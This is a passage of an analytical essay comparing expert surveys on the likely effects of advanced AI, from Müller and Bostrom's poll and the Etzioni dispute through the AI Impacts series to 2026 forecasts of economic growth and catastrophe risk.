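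The groups may have pictured different technologies. In the AGI group, 46% named whole brain emulation (copying the workings of a human brain in software) among the approaches likely to contribute most to HLMI, while nobody in TOP100 did. Copies of human minds could have very different consequences from machines built another way, even at the same level of intelligence. Some experts may also appear in more than one group, so the four comparisons in the table may not be independent.

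A better test would compare individuals within each group, to see whether those who thought superintelligence more likely also gave extreme outcomes more probability. Müller and Bostrom don't report this comparison, but it could be made with their raw data. It would remove the effect of differences between groups, although someone generally drawn to dramatic forecasts might still give high answers to both questions.

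Bostrom writes in his book that he considers it more likely than the survey respondents did that superintelligence will soon follow human-level machines. He also calls his outlook on the consequences "more polarized", because he considers an extremely good or extremely bad outcome somewhat more likely than a balanced one. He warns readers not to draw strong conclusions from the survey, because of its small samples, selection biases and, above all, the unreliability of subjective opinions.

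### Etzioni's poll and the reply

In September 2016, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, challenged Bostrom's use of expert surveys in *MIT Technology Review*. Relying on a poll of his own, he claimed that few of the people who should really know believe AI is a threat to humanity. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent one anonymous question to 193 of its fellows, members honored for sustained contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty fellows replied, about 41%. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it to take more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never".

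Etzioni argued that anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Since 92.5% of the fellows had chosen "in more than 25 years" or "never", he concluded that they didn't regard superintelligence as a threat.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "in more than 25 years", but he was worried. He replied to Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, written with the political scientist Allan Dafoe, a research associate at Bostrom's institute. They point out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. He had inferred their views on that from their predictions about timing, and the inference fails for anyone who thinks a distant danger is worth preparing for. By the same reasoning, they write, we should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They add that Etzioni could just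 as well have counted everyone who did not choose "never" and announced that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

His results don't contradict Müller and Bostrom's either. The median TOP100 respondent gave HLMI an even chance of existing by 2050, which was 34 years away in 2016. Superintelligence would presumably come later, so most of that group could also have chosen "in more than 25 years". According to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a more detailed analysis by Dafoe and Russell found the two surveys' results similar. Bostrom thought his respondents had given too little probability to late dates.

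Dafoe and Russell are right about the inference, but their evidence that experts are worried needs some care. They report that more than half of the TOP100 respondents gave at least a 15% chance to an impact that was on balance bad or extremely bad. This shows that the group's 21% average for the two bad outcomes did not come entirely from a few extreme pessimists. But only 29 people in the group responded, so "more than half" could be as few as 15. The statistic also combines two very different outcomes. Of the 21%, 13 points were for "on balance bad" and only 8 for the existential catastrophe in the article's title.

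Choosing TOP100 did let them avoid the most common complaint about the survey. The blogger Scott Alexander later wrote on Slate Star Codex that it had oversampled "experts at weird futurist conferences". The complaint is fair about the overall averages, though the description doesn't fit the rather sceptical philosophers at Thessaloniki. Weighted by number of responses, the two conference groups together gave existential catastrophe a probability of about 22%, while EETN and TOP100 together gave it about 7%. The overall figure of 18% mostly reflects the conference groups, so it is misleading to quote it as the opinion of AI experts.

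Etzioni responded in November 2016 that he still disagreed with Dafoe and Russell on many details, but agreed that claims about the risk of AI should rest on data. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. Neither side had the data to settle their argument, because Müller and Bostrom had asked about consequences but told respondents to assume only HLMI, and Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive.

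## The AI Impacts surveys of machine-learning researchers, 2016–2024

AI Impacts ran the first of its four surveys in 2016, the same year as Etzioni's poll. The survey asked a larger group of researchers when HLMI would arrive and how it would affect humanity. AI Impacts invites authors from leading AI venues, so its sample depends less than Müller and Bostrom's on who attended a particular conference.

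| Answers collected | Respondents | Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The respondent counts come from AI Impacts. The first three dates come from Grace and colleagues, and the last comes from Portfolio. Each date summarises many forecasts. In 2023, 1,714 people gave three estimates each, for example the years by which they gave HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

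The forecast date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier over the next fourteen months. During those months, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and many people signed two public letters about AI safety.

AI Impacts has asked nearly the same questions in each survey, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It has also always kept its every-task definition of HLMI. The series therefore can't directly show how answers change when respondents assume a more capable machine. But it does show how much answers change between surveys when the definition stays the same, which we need to know before attributing a difference between two surveys to their definitions.

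### The five outcomes from 2016 to 2023

In 2016, Grace and colleagues found median probabilities of 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for an on-balance good one, 20% for a neutral one, 10% for an on-balance bad one and 5% for an extremely bad one. If we scale these medians to add to 100% and score the outcomes from −2 (extremely bad) to +2 (extremely good), the average is 0.56, a little over halfway from neutral to "on balance good".

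The average Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 also fell between those two points. Their new respondents assumed a somewhat weaker machine than those who had already taken part in 2016. Comparing the two groups would still be a weak test of whether people give more extreme answers about stronger machines, because the two machines are not very different and one group had seen such questions before.

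For the later rounds, Grace and colleagues concentrate on the extremely bad outcome:

| Answers collected | Median for "extremely bad" | Mean for "extremely bad" | Respondents who gave it at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | – | – |
| 2022 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2023 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The medians show no change over seven years, but the mean fell by five percentage points between 2022 and 2023 because fewer people gave high answers. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the fall. The standard error of the difference would be largest if every respondent had answered either 0% or 100%, and even then it would be about 1.6 points, a third of the fall.

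The wider range of conferences in 2023 doesn't seem to explain it either. Grace and colleagues invited only NeurIPS and ICML authors in the earlier rounds and added four more venues in 2023. Where they checked, the 2023 respondents from the original two venues had very similar opinions to the other respondents.

AI Impacts also reports that the mean probability of extreme outcomes, good or bad, fell slightly between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while the forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years closer. In the Winter Intelligence poll, participants who named later dates gave neutral outcomes more probability, which suggested that people who expect AI soon also expect it to bring more change. If that were a general rule, answers should have become more extreme in 2023. Perhaps some people who had spent a year using chatbots pictured HLMI as a better chatbot, and found it less alien than what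 they would have imagined in 2022, but AI Impacts didn't ask respondents what they were picturing.

The change also affects comparisons with Müller and Bostrom's survey. The AI Impacts respondents most resemble that survey's EETN and TOP100 groups, who were also published AI researchers and whose combined mean probability for existential catastrophe was about 7%. The corresponding AI Impacts means, which assume a stronger machine, are 14% and 9%. These higher figures are not good evidence that the stronger assumption made respondents more worried. The two AI Impacts means differ by five percentage points even though they concern the same machine, and the lower one is only about two points above the earlier survey's 7%.

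### Hopes and fears in the same person

The 2023 round shows most clearly how individual respondents divided their probability between good and bad outcomes. Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48.4% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 58.6% of net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Among all respondents, 64% gave each extreme a probability above zero, which is a looser test than the 5% threshold.

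The answers mostly reflect uncertainty within individual respondents rather than disagreement between them. If the field were divided into optimists and pessimists, we would expect the optimists to assign catastrophe a probability near zero.

Among all respondents, 57.8% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. Net optimists were 68.3% of the sample, and 48.4% of them gave it at least 5%. These optimists make up 33% of the sample and 57% of everyone who gave an extremely bad outcome that much probability, so most of the researchers who take the possibility of catastrophe seriously, by this measure, expect AI to turn out well on balance. A headline such as "most AI researchers see at least a 5% risk of catastrophe" is correct, but readers may well assume that most of those researchers are pessimists.

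AI Impacts' summary of the results says that "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together". This is fair if any probability above zero counts as a dire concern. If the threshold is 5%, slightly fewer than half of the optimists have a dire concern.

Respondents also disagreed considerably with one another. One in ten gave at least a 25% chance to outcomes about as bad as human extinction, while about 42% gave less than a 5% chance. These two groups would probably disagree about how much society should spend on preventing such outcomes, even if most of them were unsure of their own numbers.

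Some researchers who see a real risk from AI also think that public concern about it is largely due to misunderstanding. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research, and about 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". If those 671 are typical of the sample, in which 58% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5% or more, then at least 13% of researchers held both views. The views are compatible, because someone can believe that most people worry about AI for bad reasons and that there are also good ones.

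### What would follow HLMI

The five-outcome question covers HLMI and anything stronger that comes after it, so it matters how strong respondents think the later machines will be. AI Impacts put several questions about this to randomly chosen parts of its sample, with between 213 and 386 people answering each one. Grace and colleagues give these median answers:

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
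| AI vastly better than humans 2 years after HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans 30 years after HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Explosive technological progress 2 years after HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress 30 years after HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The intelligence-explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

These opinions barely changed over seven years, although the predicted date for HLMI moved fourteen years earlier. The typical respondent seems to have come to expect human-level machines sooner, but not to expect them to improve any faster after they arrive.

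Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a similar median for the two-year step, 10%, but a higher one for thirty years, 75%. The higher figure is slightly surprising, because AI Impacts defines HLMI as a more capable machine, one that already beats workers at every task and so has less far to go to become vastly better than them. The likely reason is that many of Müller and Bostrom's respondents came from a conference on AGI. Their TOP100 group gave 50% for thirty years, close to the AI Impacts figures.

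Respondents also thought explosive progress within thirty years of HLMI was more likely than vastly superhuman AI, with medians of 80% and 60%. Someone who held both median views would have to give at least a 20% chance to futures in which technology advances explosively but no AI is vastly better than humans. That could happen if many machines, each only slightly better than a good engineer, worked day and night. So a respondent might expect an extreme outcome, good or bad, without expecting superintelligence. If many do, their answers about HLMI and about far more capable AI should differ less than they otherwise would.

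The question about an intelligence explosion was more abstract. Respondents read an argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements to those systems will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster over less than five years. AI Impacts then asked how likely the argument is to be broadly correct.

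The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being correct, but gave only a 20% chance to explosive progress within two years of HLMI. These answers are compatible because the argument is conditional, allows five years, and its conclusion is only that the loop "could" have this effect. HLMI can also be feasible before anyone uses it, so a researcher who thinks laboratories will be slow to automate their work can accept the argument and still expect no dramatic change soon after HLMI.

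The middle category also obscures how widely respondents disagreed. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found that 12% of respondents thought the argument quite likely to be correct, 17% likely, 21% about as likely as not and 24% unlikely. The largest group, 26%, thought it quite unlikely, meaning it had at most a 20% chance of being correct. In these rounded figures, half of the respondents thought the argument at least about as likely as not to be correct.

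The 2023 panel's median estimate of the chance of vastly superhuman AI within thirty years of HLMI was 60%, and its mean estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 9%. By the same rough calculation as for Müller and Bostrom's panel, the chance of an extremely bad outcome in futures with such AI could be between zero and 15% (9 divided by 60). The upper end is much lower than the 50% for Müller and Bostrom's panel, mainly because the AI Impacts panel gave the worst outcome a lower probability and the calculation here excludes outcomes that are bad on balance but not extremely bad.

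As with Müller and Bostrom's survey, it would be more informative to check whether the individuals who expect vastly superhuman AI also give extreme outcomes more probability. Grace and colleagues don't make this comparison in their article, which discusses what follows HLMI under AI progress and the five outcomes under social impacts. Nearly everyone in 2023 answered the five-outcome question, and about 280 of them also estimated the chance of vastly superhuman AI, which is enough for any correlation stronger than about 0.12 to be statistically significant. AI Impacts also links to open-source code for a reanalysis of the 2023 survey, which an interested reader may be able to build on.

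Even a clear correlation between expecting superintelligence sooner and expecting larger effects from it might not show how any one respondent would answer if told to assume a stronger machine. People who have read a lot about superintelligence might hold both views because the same books and essays argue for both. Grace and colleagues note that respondents who had thought more about AI risks seemed to give higher probabilities of extinction.

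### The extinction question

AI Impacts has asked its extinction question, which also covers a comparable loss of human power, since 2022. There are now three versions. The general version asks about future AI advances of any kind, and another asks only about humans being unable to control future advanced AI systems. A third, new in 2023, repeats the general version but allows only the next 100 years. Grace and colleagues report these results:

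| Version | Answers collected | Number of answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 |
| Failure to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 |
| Failure to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 |
| Within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 |

Each respondent saw only one of the three versions, chosen at random. About a quarter answered the 100-year version, and the rest answered one of the other two. Some readers took the first figure to mean that most people had skipped the subject, a misunderstanding Katja Grace addresses in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Nearly everyone also answered the five-outcome question, so the survey measured almost every respondent's opinion of extinction or a similar outcome twice.

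In 2023, the mean answer to the general version was 16%, more than three times the median of 5%. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, which means that a quarter of the respondents answered at least 19%. Quoting either the median or the mean alone is misleading, because the median leaves out this large worried minority and few respondents answered close to 16%.

In both years, the version about control got a higher answer than the general version, though it should have got an equal or lower one. The general version covers every case in which humans lose control of AI and go extinct as a result, because future AI advances would have caused the extinction. It also covers other cases, such as a war that people deliberately fight with AI weapons. The difference of 3.2 points in 2023 is about 2.7 times its standard error, too large to dismiss as an accident of who received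 which version. People often judge a specific story more likely than a vaguer description that includes it, because the story is easier to imagine. Respondents to the general version may have thought little, or not at all, about loss of control.

The 100-year limit had little effect. Taken at face value, the estimates of 14.4% with the limit and 16.2% without it imply that respondents placed nearly nine-tenths of the risk within a century. This is consistent with their forecast of an even chance of HLMI by 2047.

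#### No assumption about HLMI

None of the three versions tells respondents to assume HLMI, so doubts about whether it will ever exist can lower their answers. But a respondent who thinks that machines will never match people at every task can still give a high answer, for instance because she fears that a much narrower system will help someone design a pandemic. We can write the general answer as

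$$P(E) = P(E \mid \text{HLMI})\,P(\text{HLMI}) + P(E \mid \text{no HLMI})\,P(\text{no HLMI})$$

where $E$ is extinction, or a comparable loss of power, caused by AI. For anyone who thinks HLMI at least as dangerous as weaker AI, $P(E)$ can't be higher than $P(E \mid \text{HLMI})$. So we would expect respondents to give "extremely bad" in the five-outcome question, which does assume HLMI, at least as much probability as they give to extinction in the general version.

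The medians cause no difficulty, since both are 5%. But the 2023 means are in the wrong order, with 9% for an extremely bad outcome given HLMI and 16.2% for extinction with no such assumption. Imagine a respondent who gives these two answers and thinks HLMI 80% likely to exist at some point. To be consistent, she would have to believe that, if HLMI never exists, weaker AI has a 45% chance of ending humanity or its power:

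$$0.162 = 0.09 \times 0.8 + 0.45 \times 0.2$$

Hardly anyone believes that. Some respondents may have thought that a permanent loss of human power would not necessarily be extremely bad, like the participant in Müller and Bostrom's survey who welcomed the replacement of humanity. More likely, people give a lower probability when they have to divide 100% among five options than when they consider a single alarming one.

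Whatever the reason, we can't compare the extinction question with the five-outcome question to learn how researchers' fears depend on how capable the AI is. That comparison would suggest that they fear AI of unspecified capability more than they fear HLMI.

Whether researchers seemed to be becoming less worried also depended on which question a reporter looked at. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome in the five-outcome question fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for the general extinction question stayed at about 16%.

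#### How much of the spread is disagreement?

Because Grace and colleagues give standard deviations for the extinction question, we can use it to separate the two kinds of spread. Score the outcome 1 if AI causes extinction or a comparable loss of power, and 0 if it doesn't. If $M$ is the panel's mean probability, the total variance of the pooled forecast is $M(1-M)$, and the variance between people is the square of the standard deviation of their answers. For the general version in 2023, this gives

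$$\frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{total variance}} = \frac{0.23^2}{0.162 \times 0.838} \approx 0.39$$

The share would be zero if everyone had answered 16.2%, and 100% if 16.2% of the respondents had been certain of extinction and the rest had ruled it out. The other versions and the 2022 answers give shares between 37% and 43%.

So roughly three-fifths of the spread comes from individual researchers' own uncertainty, and two-fifths from disagreement among them about how worried to be. The true share of disagreement may be somewhat lower, since careless answers and different readings of the question also push the answers apart. The large share of individual uncertainty fits the answers about the five outcomes, which suggest that some optimists also fear catastrophe.

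### December 2024

AI Impacts collected its most recent survey responses in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio. It invited people who had published at the same six venues as in the previous round. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

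The median answer to the general extinction question was now 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%, up from 16.2%. The mean for the three versions together was 18.2%. The Czech news site SMARTmania also reports the doubled median in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, and notes that 1,489 people answered. Both articles are about the danger of extinction and neither gives figures for the five outcomes, so they don't show whether the probability of neutral or extremely good outcomes also changed.

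The underlying change was modest, even though the median doubled. People like round numbers, and few of them answer 7% or 8%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of the respondents say 10% or more. If the share is already close to half, a few more people in every hundred can be enough to cause that jump.

In 2023, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents answered at least 10%, depending on the version of the question. The control version must have had the highest share, because it was the only one with a median of 10%. Given the number of answers to each version, the combined share for all three must have been between about 44% and 48%. In December 2024 it was 51%, an increase of three to seven percentage points.

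The mean answer also rose, from about 16.6% in 2023 (averaged across the three versions, weighted by number of answers) to 18.2% in 2024. That 1.6-point rise is about twice the standard error if individual answers varied as much in 2024 as in 2023. Researchers probably became a little more worried, but their level of worry came nowhere near doubling.

Over the three rounds from 2022 to 2024, there is no steady relation between how soon respondents expected HLMI and how dangerous they thought AI would be. The change in 2024 did coincide with an expected HLMI date five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. But between 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved thirteen years earlier, while answers to the general extinction question stayed almost the same.

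The growing worry didn't produce agreement about how fast to go. AI Impacts asked which pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents feel most optimistic about humanity's future:

| Preferred pace | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster than now | 38% | 34% |
| The current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Slower than now | 35% | 34% |

The main change was among those who wanted a slower pace. According to Portfolio, the proportion who chose "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. In both rounds, about seven in ten respondents thought society should prioritize AI safety research more.

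These answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and opinion may have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. That is well above the 34% who preferred a slower pace in December 2024, but the two surveys asked different questions. A person can want to stop work on the most advanced systems because of a particular danger and still feel most hopeful about a future in which AI as a whole advances quickly.

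## Surveys that put several levels of AI progress to the same people

The AI Impacts series shows that answers can shift by several percentage points between surveys even when the assumed level of AI stays the same. The best way to find out how much the level of AI affects answers is to ask the same people about weaker and stronger systems.

Suppose one expert gives a bad outcome a 2% chance if AI is weak and 6% if it is strong, while a more pessimistic expert gives it 20% and 30%. If one survey asks only the pessimist about weak AI and another asks only the optimist about strong AI, the estimate falls from 20% to 6%, and experts seem to fear strong AI less. If a single survey asks both experts both questions, the average rises from 11% to 18%. Each expert's general pessimism and personal idea of what counts as "bad" affect both answers, so they mostly cancel out when we subtract one answer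 from the other.

No published survey appears to have asked the same experts the five-outcome question twice, once assuming AGI and once assuming superintelligence. The closest substitutes ask people to assume slow or rapid AI progress and then forecast something narrower, such as economic growth or the risk of a catastrophe.

Respondents who see slow and rapid progress side by side can tell that the researchers care about the difference, and may feel they ought to give different answers for each. Researchers could avoid this problem by showing each person only one randomly chosen level of progress, but they would need many more people and could no longer see how any one person's answers change.

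### The economists' three scenarios

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast the United States economy. The AI specialists came from companies that develop or apply leading models and from policy organisations such as think tanks. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Each respondent gave an overall forecast, then assumed in turn that AI progress up to 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid, and forecast the same quantities again. These are some of the abilities that define each scenario:

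| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| General role | Capable assistant | Effective collaborator | Surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks |
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research take months or even days |
| Freelance programming | Half of the jobs that take an experienced person a day | Almost all jobs that take five days | Better than every freelance software engineer |
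| Robots | Can unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as quickly as people | Can help in any home or factory |

An ability counts only if AI can use it as cheaply and reliably as humans do today. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties might delay its use.

The rapid scenario describes less capable AI than AI Impacts' HLMI, which must beat human workers at every task, but a machine that fits the scenario would probably meet Müller and Bostrom's looser definition. Because respondents judged which scenario would be the closest match, a world with superintelligence in 2030 would also count as rapid progress.

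The assumption also stops at 2030, while some of the forecasts run to 2050. In the slow scenario, AI has another twenty years to improve, and a respondent may well think it will have caught up by 2050. Her 2050 forecasts would then be similar in the slow and rapid scenarios, even if she believes that strong AI transforms the economy.

The survey took eight hours on average, and Karger and colleagues paid the experts $100 an hour. This probably led to more careful answers than a quick questionnaire would, but only 147 of the 4,866 experts they contacted finished it, about 3%. The economists who finished were younger, less often cited and more often European than those invited, and only two were in the category of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, which changed the results very little. If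 people accepted because they were unusually interested in AI, this reweighting can't correct for it.

### Forecasts of growth

The median forecasts for annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) are below. "2030" stands for the average over 2025–2029 and "2050" for the average over 2045–2049.

| Group | Overall, 2030 | Rapid, 2030 | Overall, 2050 | Rapid, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
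| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the economists' median forecast for annual economic growth in 2050 was 2% under slow progress and 2.8% under moderate progress. Under rapid progress it was 3.5%, which is 1.5 percentage points higher than under slow progress. By 2050, the economy would be about 25% larger under rapid progress than on the economists' overall forecast. But growth of 3.5% is still below the US average of about 4% between 1951 and 1973.

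The economists' overall forecast looks oddly low at first, because they also expected AI to improve a good deal. On average, they gave 39% to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's own summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, puts the AI specialists' combined probability for moderate and rapid progress at 62%, almost the same as the economists' 61%. Yet if we weight the economists' three growth forecasts by their probabilities, we get

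$$0.386 \times 2.0 + 0.474 \times 2.8 + 0.140 \times 3.5 \approx 2.6$$

which is very close to their overall answer of 2.5%. They simply don't expect even moderately capable AI to raise growth much within this period. In their written explanations, the most common reason was that people take decades to put a new technology to full use, as they did with electricity and personal computers. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

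The groups' median overall forecasts for 2050 were within half a percentage point of each other, but their medians assuming rapid progress spanned 1.8 points. Overall forecasts alone would not have shown most of this difference, because each group gave rapid progress a low probability, so its forecast for that scenario had little effect on its overall forecast.

### Wider ranges, mostly in one direction

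For the overall forecast and the rapid scenario only, respondents also gave a low and a high figure for growth, with a 10% chance that growth would be below the low one and a 10% chance that it would be above the high one. Karger and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's figures and averaged the curves across each group. For the economists in 2030, the middle 80% of the averaged curve runs from 0.7% to 4.6% growth in the overall forecast and from 1.2% to 6.4% under rapid progress, which is a range about a third wider.

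This is more striking than it may look, because an assumption normally removes uncertainty. For anyone whose forecasts are consistent with one another,

$$\text{Var}(g) = E[\text{Var}(g \mid S)] + \text{Var}(E[g \mid S])$$

where $g$ is growth and $S$ is the scenario. The overall variance on the left contains everything she doubts within each scenario, plus her doubt about which scenario will happen. The rapid forecast leaves out the second kind of doubt. If its variance is larger all the same, her variance under slow and moderate progress must on average be smaller than her overall variance. So a consistent forecaster with the economists' pattern is more certain about the effects of weaker AI than about those of stronger AI.

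These results only partly fit the idea that people give more extreme answers about stronger machines. Under that idea, probability should move from the middle towards both ends, but both ends of the growth range for 2030 moved up, the upper end by much more. The range for labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, fell, mostly at the lower end. The economists' plausible range for 2030 was 56.9% to 65.2% overall and 53.1% to 64.4% under rapid progress.

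The averaged curve combines each economist's own uncertainty with differences between economists, so its wider range doesn't prove that they disagreed more with one another. As a rough comparison, the median low and high figures from individual economists for growth in 2030 under rapid progress are 1.2% and 5.5%, a range of 4.3 points, against 5.2 points for the averaged curve. If both distributions have about the same shape, the typical economist's own uncertainty accounts for around two-thirds of the total variance, because variance grows with the square of the width.

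### Disagreement over pace and over effects

Two forecasters can disagree about growth because one expects faster AI progress, or because one expects more growth from the same progress. The scenarios make it possible to tell these apart. Here is an imaginary panel with only two scenarios, slow and rapid, in which everyone expects 2% growth if progress is slow:

| Expert | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Overall expected growth |
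|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 30% | 3% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 10% | 7% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 30% | 7% | 3.5% |

The variance of the four overall forecasts is 0.29. If everyone agreed that the chance of rapid progress is 20% but kept their own views of its effects, the forecasts would be 2.2, 2.2, 3.0 and 3.0%, with a variance of 0.16. If they instead kept their original probabilities but agreed that rapid progress would bring 5% growth, the forecasts would be 2.3, 2.9, 2.3 and 2.9%, with a variance of 0.09.

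Disagreement over effects accounts for 0.16 of the original variance and disagreement over pace for 0.09. The remaining 0.04 comes from the two combined, because the chance of rapid progress matters more to an expert who expects it to have large effects. In this panel, debating the effects of AI would reduce the experts' disagreement more than debating how fast AI will improve.

Karger and colleagues applied a similar decomposition to their real data and concluded that disagreement about the long run comes mainly from different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI. They present this as a challenge to Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that forecasters largely share the same economic logic but disagree about whether such AI will arrive. They also found far more disagreement within groups than between them.

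The economists' median forecasts help explain the result. The economists disagreed widely about the pace of progress: among the middle half, the probability they gave to slow progress ranged from about 17% to 60%. But the median forecasts were 2% growth under slow progress and 2.8% under moderate progress, so an economist who moved 43 percentage points of probability from slow to moderate would raise her growth forecast by only about a third of a percentage point.

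The blogger behind Bayesian Investor (2026), who took part as a superforecaster, shows the difference better than the averages do. The blogger gave rapid progress a 49% chance, the highest of any superforecaster and about four times the group's average. For the twenty years from 2030, the blogger forecast growth of 32% a year, which would double the economy every two and a half years. Confidence in rapid progress can't explain the growth forecast, because someone certain of rapid progress who shared the other superforecasters' median opinion of its effects would have forecast about 4% a year.

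This also matters for the five-outcome question, where experts who answer "neutral" may just be picturing a weaker machine than their colleagues. The economists' study suggests that people can agree on a fairly detailed description of the machine and still disagree about what it would do. But this evidence is only about the economy, where adoption and investment matter a great deal. People may disagree about extinction for quite different reasons.

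### Why growth doesn't measure good and bad outcomes

Nobody can say whether 3.5% growth is "on balance good" or "more or less neutral" without knowing who gets the money and what else happens. Under rapid progress, the economists' median forecasts for 2050 also had labor force participation falling from 62% to 55% and the wealthiest tenth of households holding 80% of all wealth, up from about 71% in 2023. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation to AI, equivalent to about 10 million jobs. Readers could see in these forecasts a richer society in which fewer people have to work, or mass unemployment and an entrenched upper class.

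Growth forecasts are an especially poor measure of catastrophic risk. Some economists did mention existential risk as a possible drag on GDP under rapid progress. But an economist who believes there is a 5% chance that AI will destroy the economy and everyone in it could still consistently give 1% growth as her 10th-percentile forecast, because the catastrophe lies entirely below that percentile. Her median would hardly change either. Forecasts at the upper end can miss a small chance of an extraordinary boom in the same way.

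Karger and colleagues point out that worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways. A world without a major war, for instance, would be likely to have both faster AI progress and faster growth. An economist who assumes rapid progress may therefore also be assuming peace, and some of the extra growth in her forecast would then come from peace rather than from AI.

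### Catastrophe forecasts from the LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, several of whose staff worked on the economists' study, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Each month, LEAP puts new questions to 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere, as well as to superforecasters and members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Its scenarios are much like those in the economists' study. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

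In May and June 2026, the panel forecast the risk of a catastrophe under both assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. These are the median expert's probabilities that AI would cause one:

| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
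| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress multiplies the experts' risk estimates by five over the longer periods and by about twelve up to 2030, though both 2030 figures are tiny. This is the most direct evidence so far that experts consider a very bad outcome more likely when they assume more capable AI. The same panel produced both rows, so the difference can't come from recruiting more worried people for the second.

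Some of the gap between 2% and 10%, however, may come from the speed of progress rather than the capability of the machines. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists alike said that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. An expert who accepts this could think that the same superintelligence would be dangerous in 2032 and fairly safe in 2070.

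Another feature of the design has the opposite effect. Slow progress until 2030 leaves seventy years in which AI could become far more capable, so the slow-progress figure for 2100 includes catastrophes that a later superintelligence might cause. If the institute had asked people to assume that AI would *never* get beyond the assistant stage, that figure would probably have been lower than 2% and the gap wider. We can't say which of the two effects is larger.

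The experts disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and push governments to impose protective rules in time. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage in a single event by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's figure was 35%.

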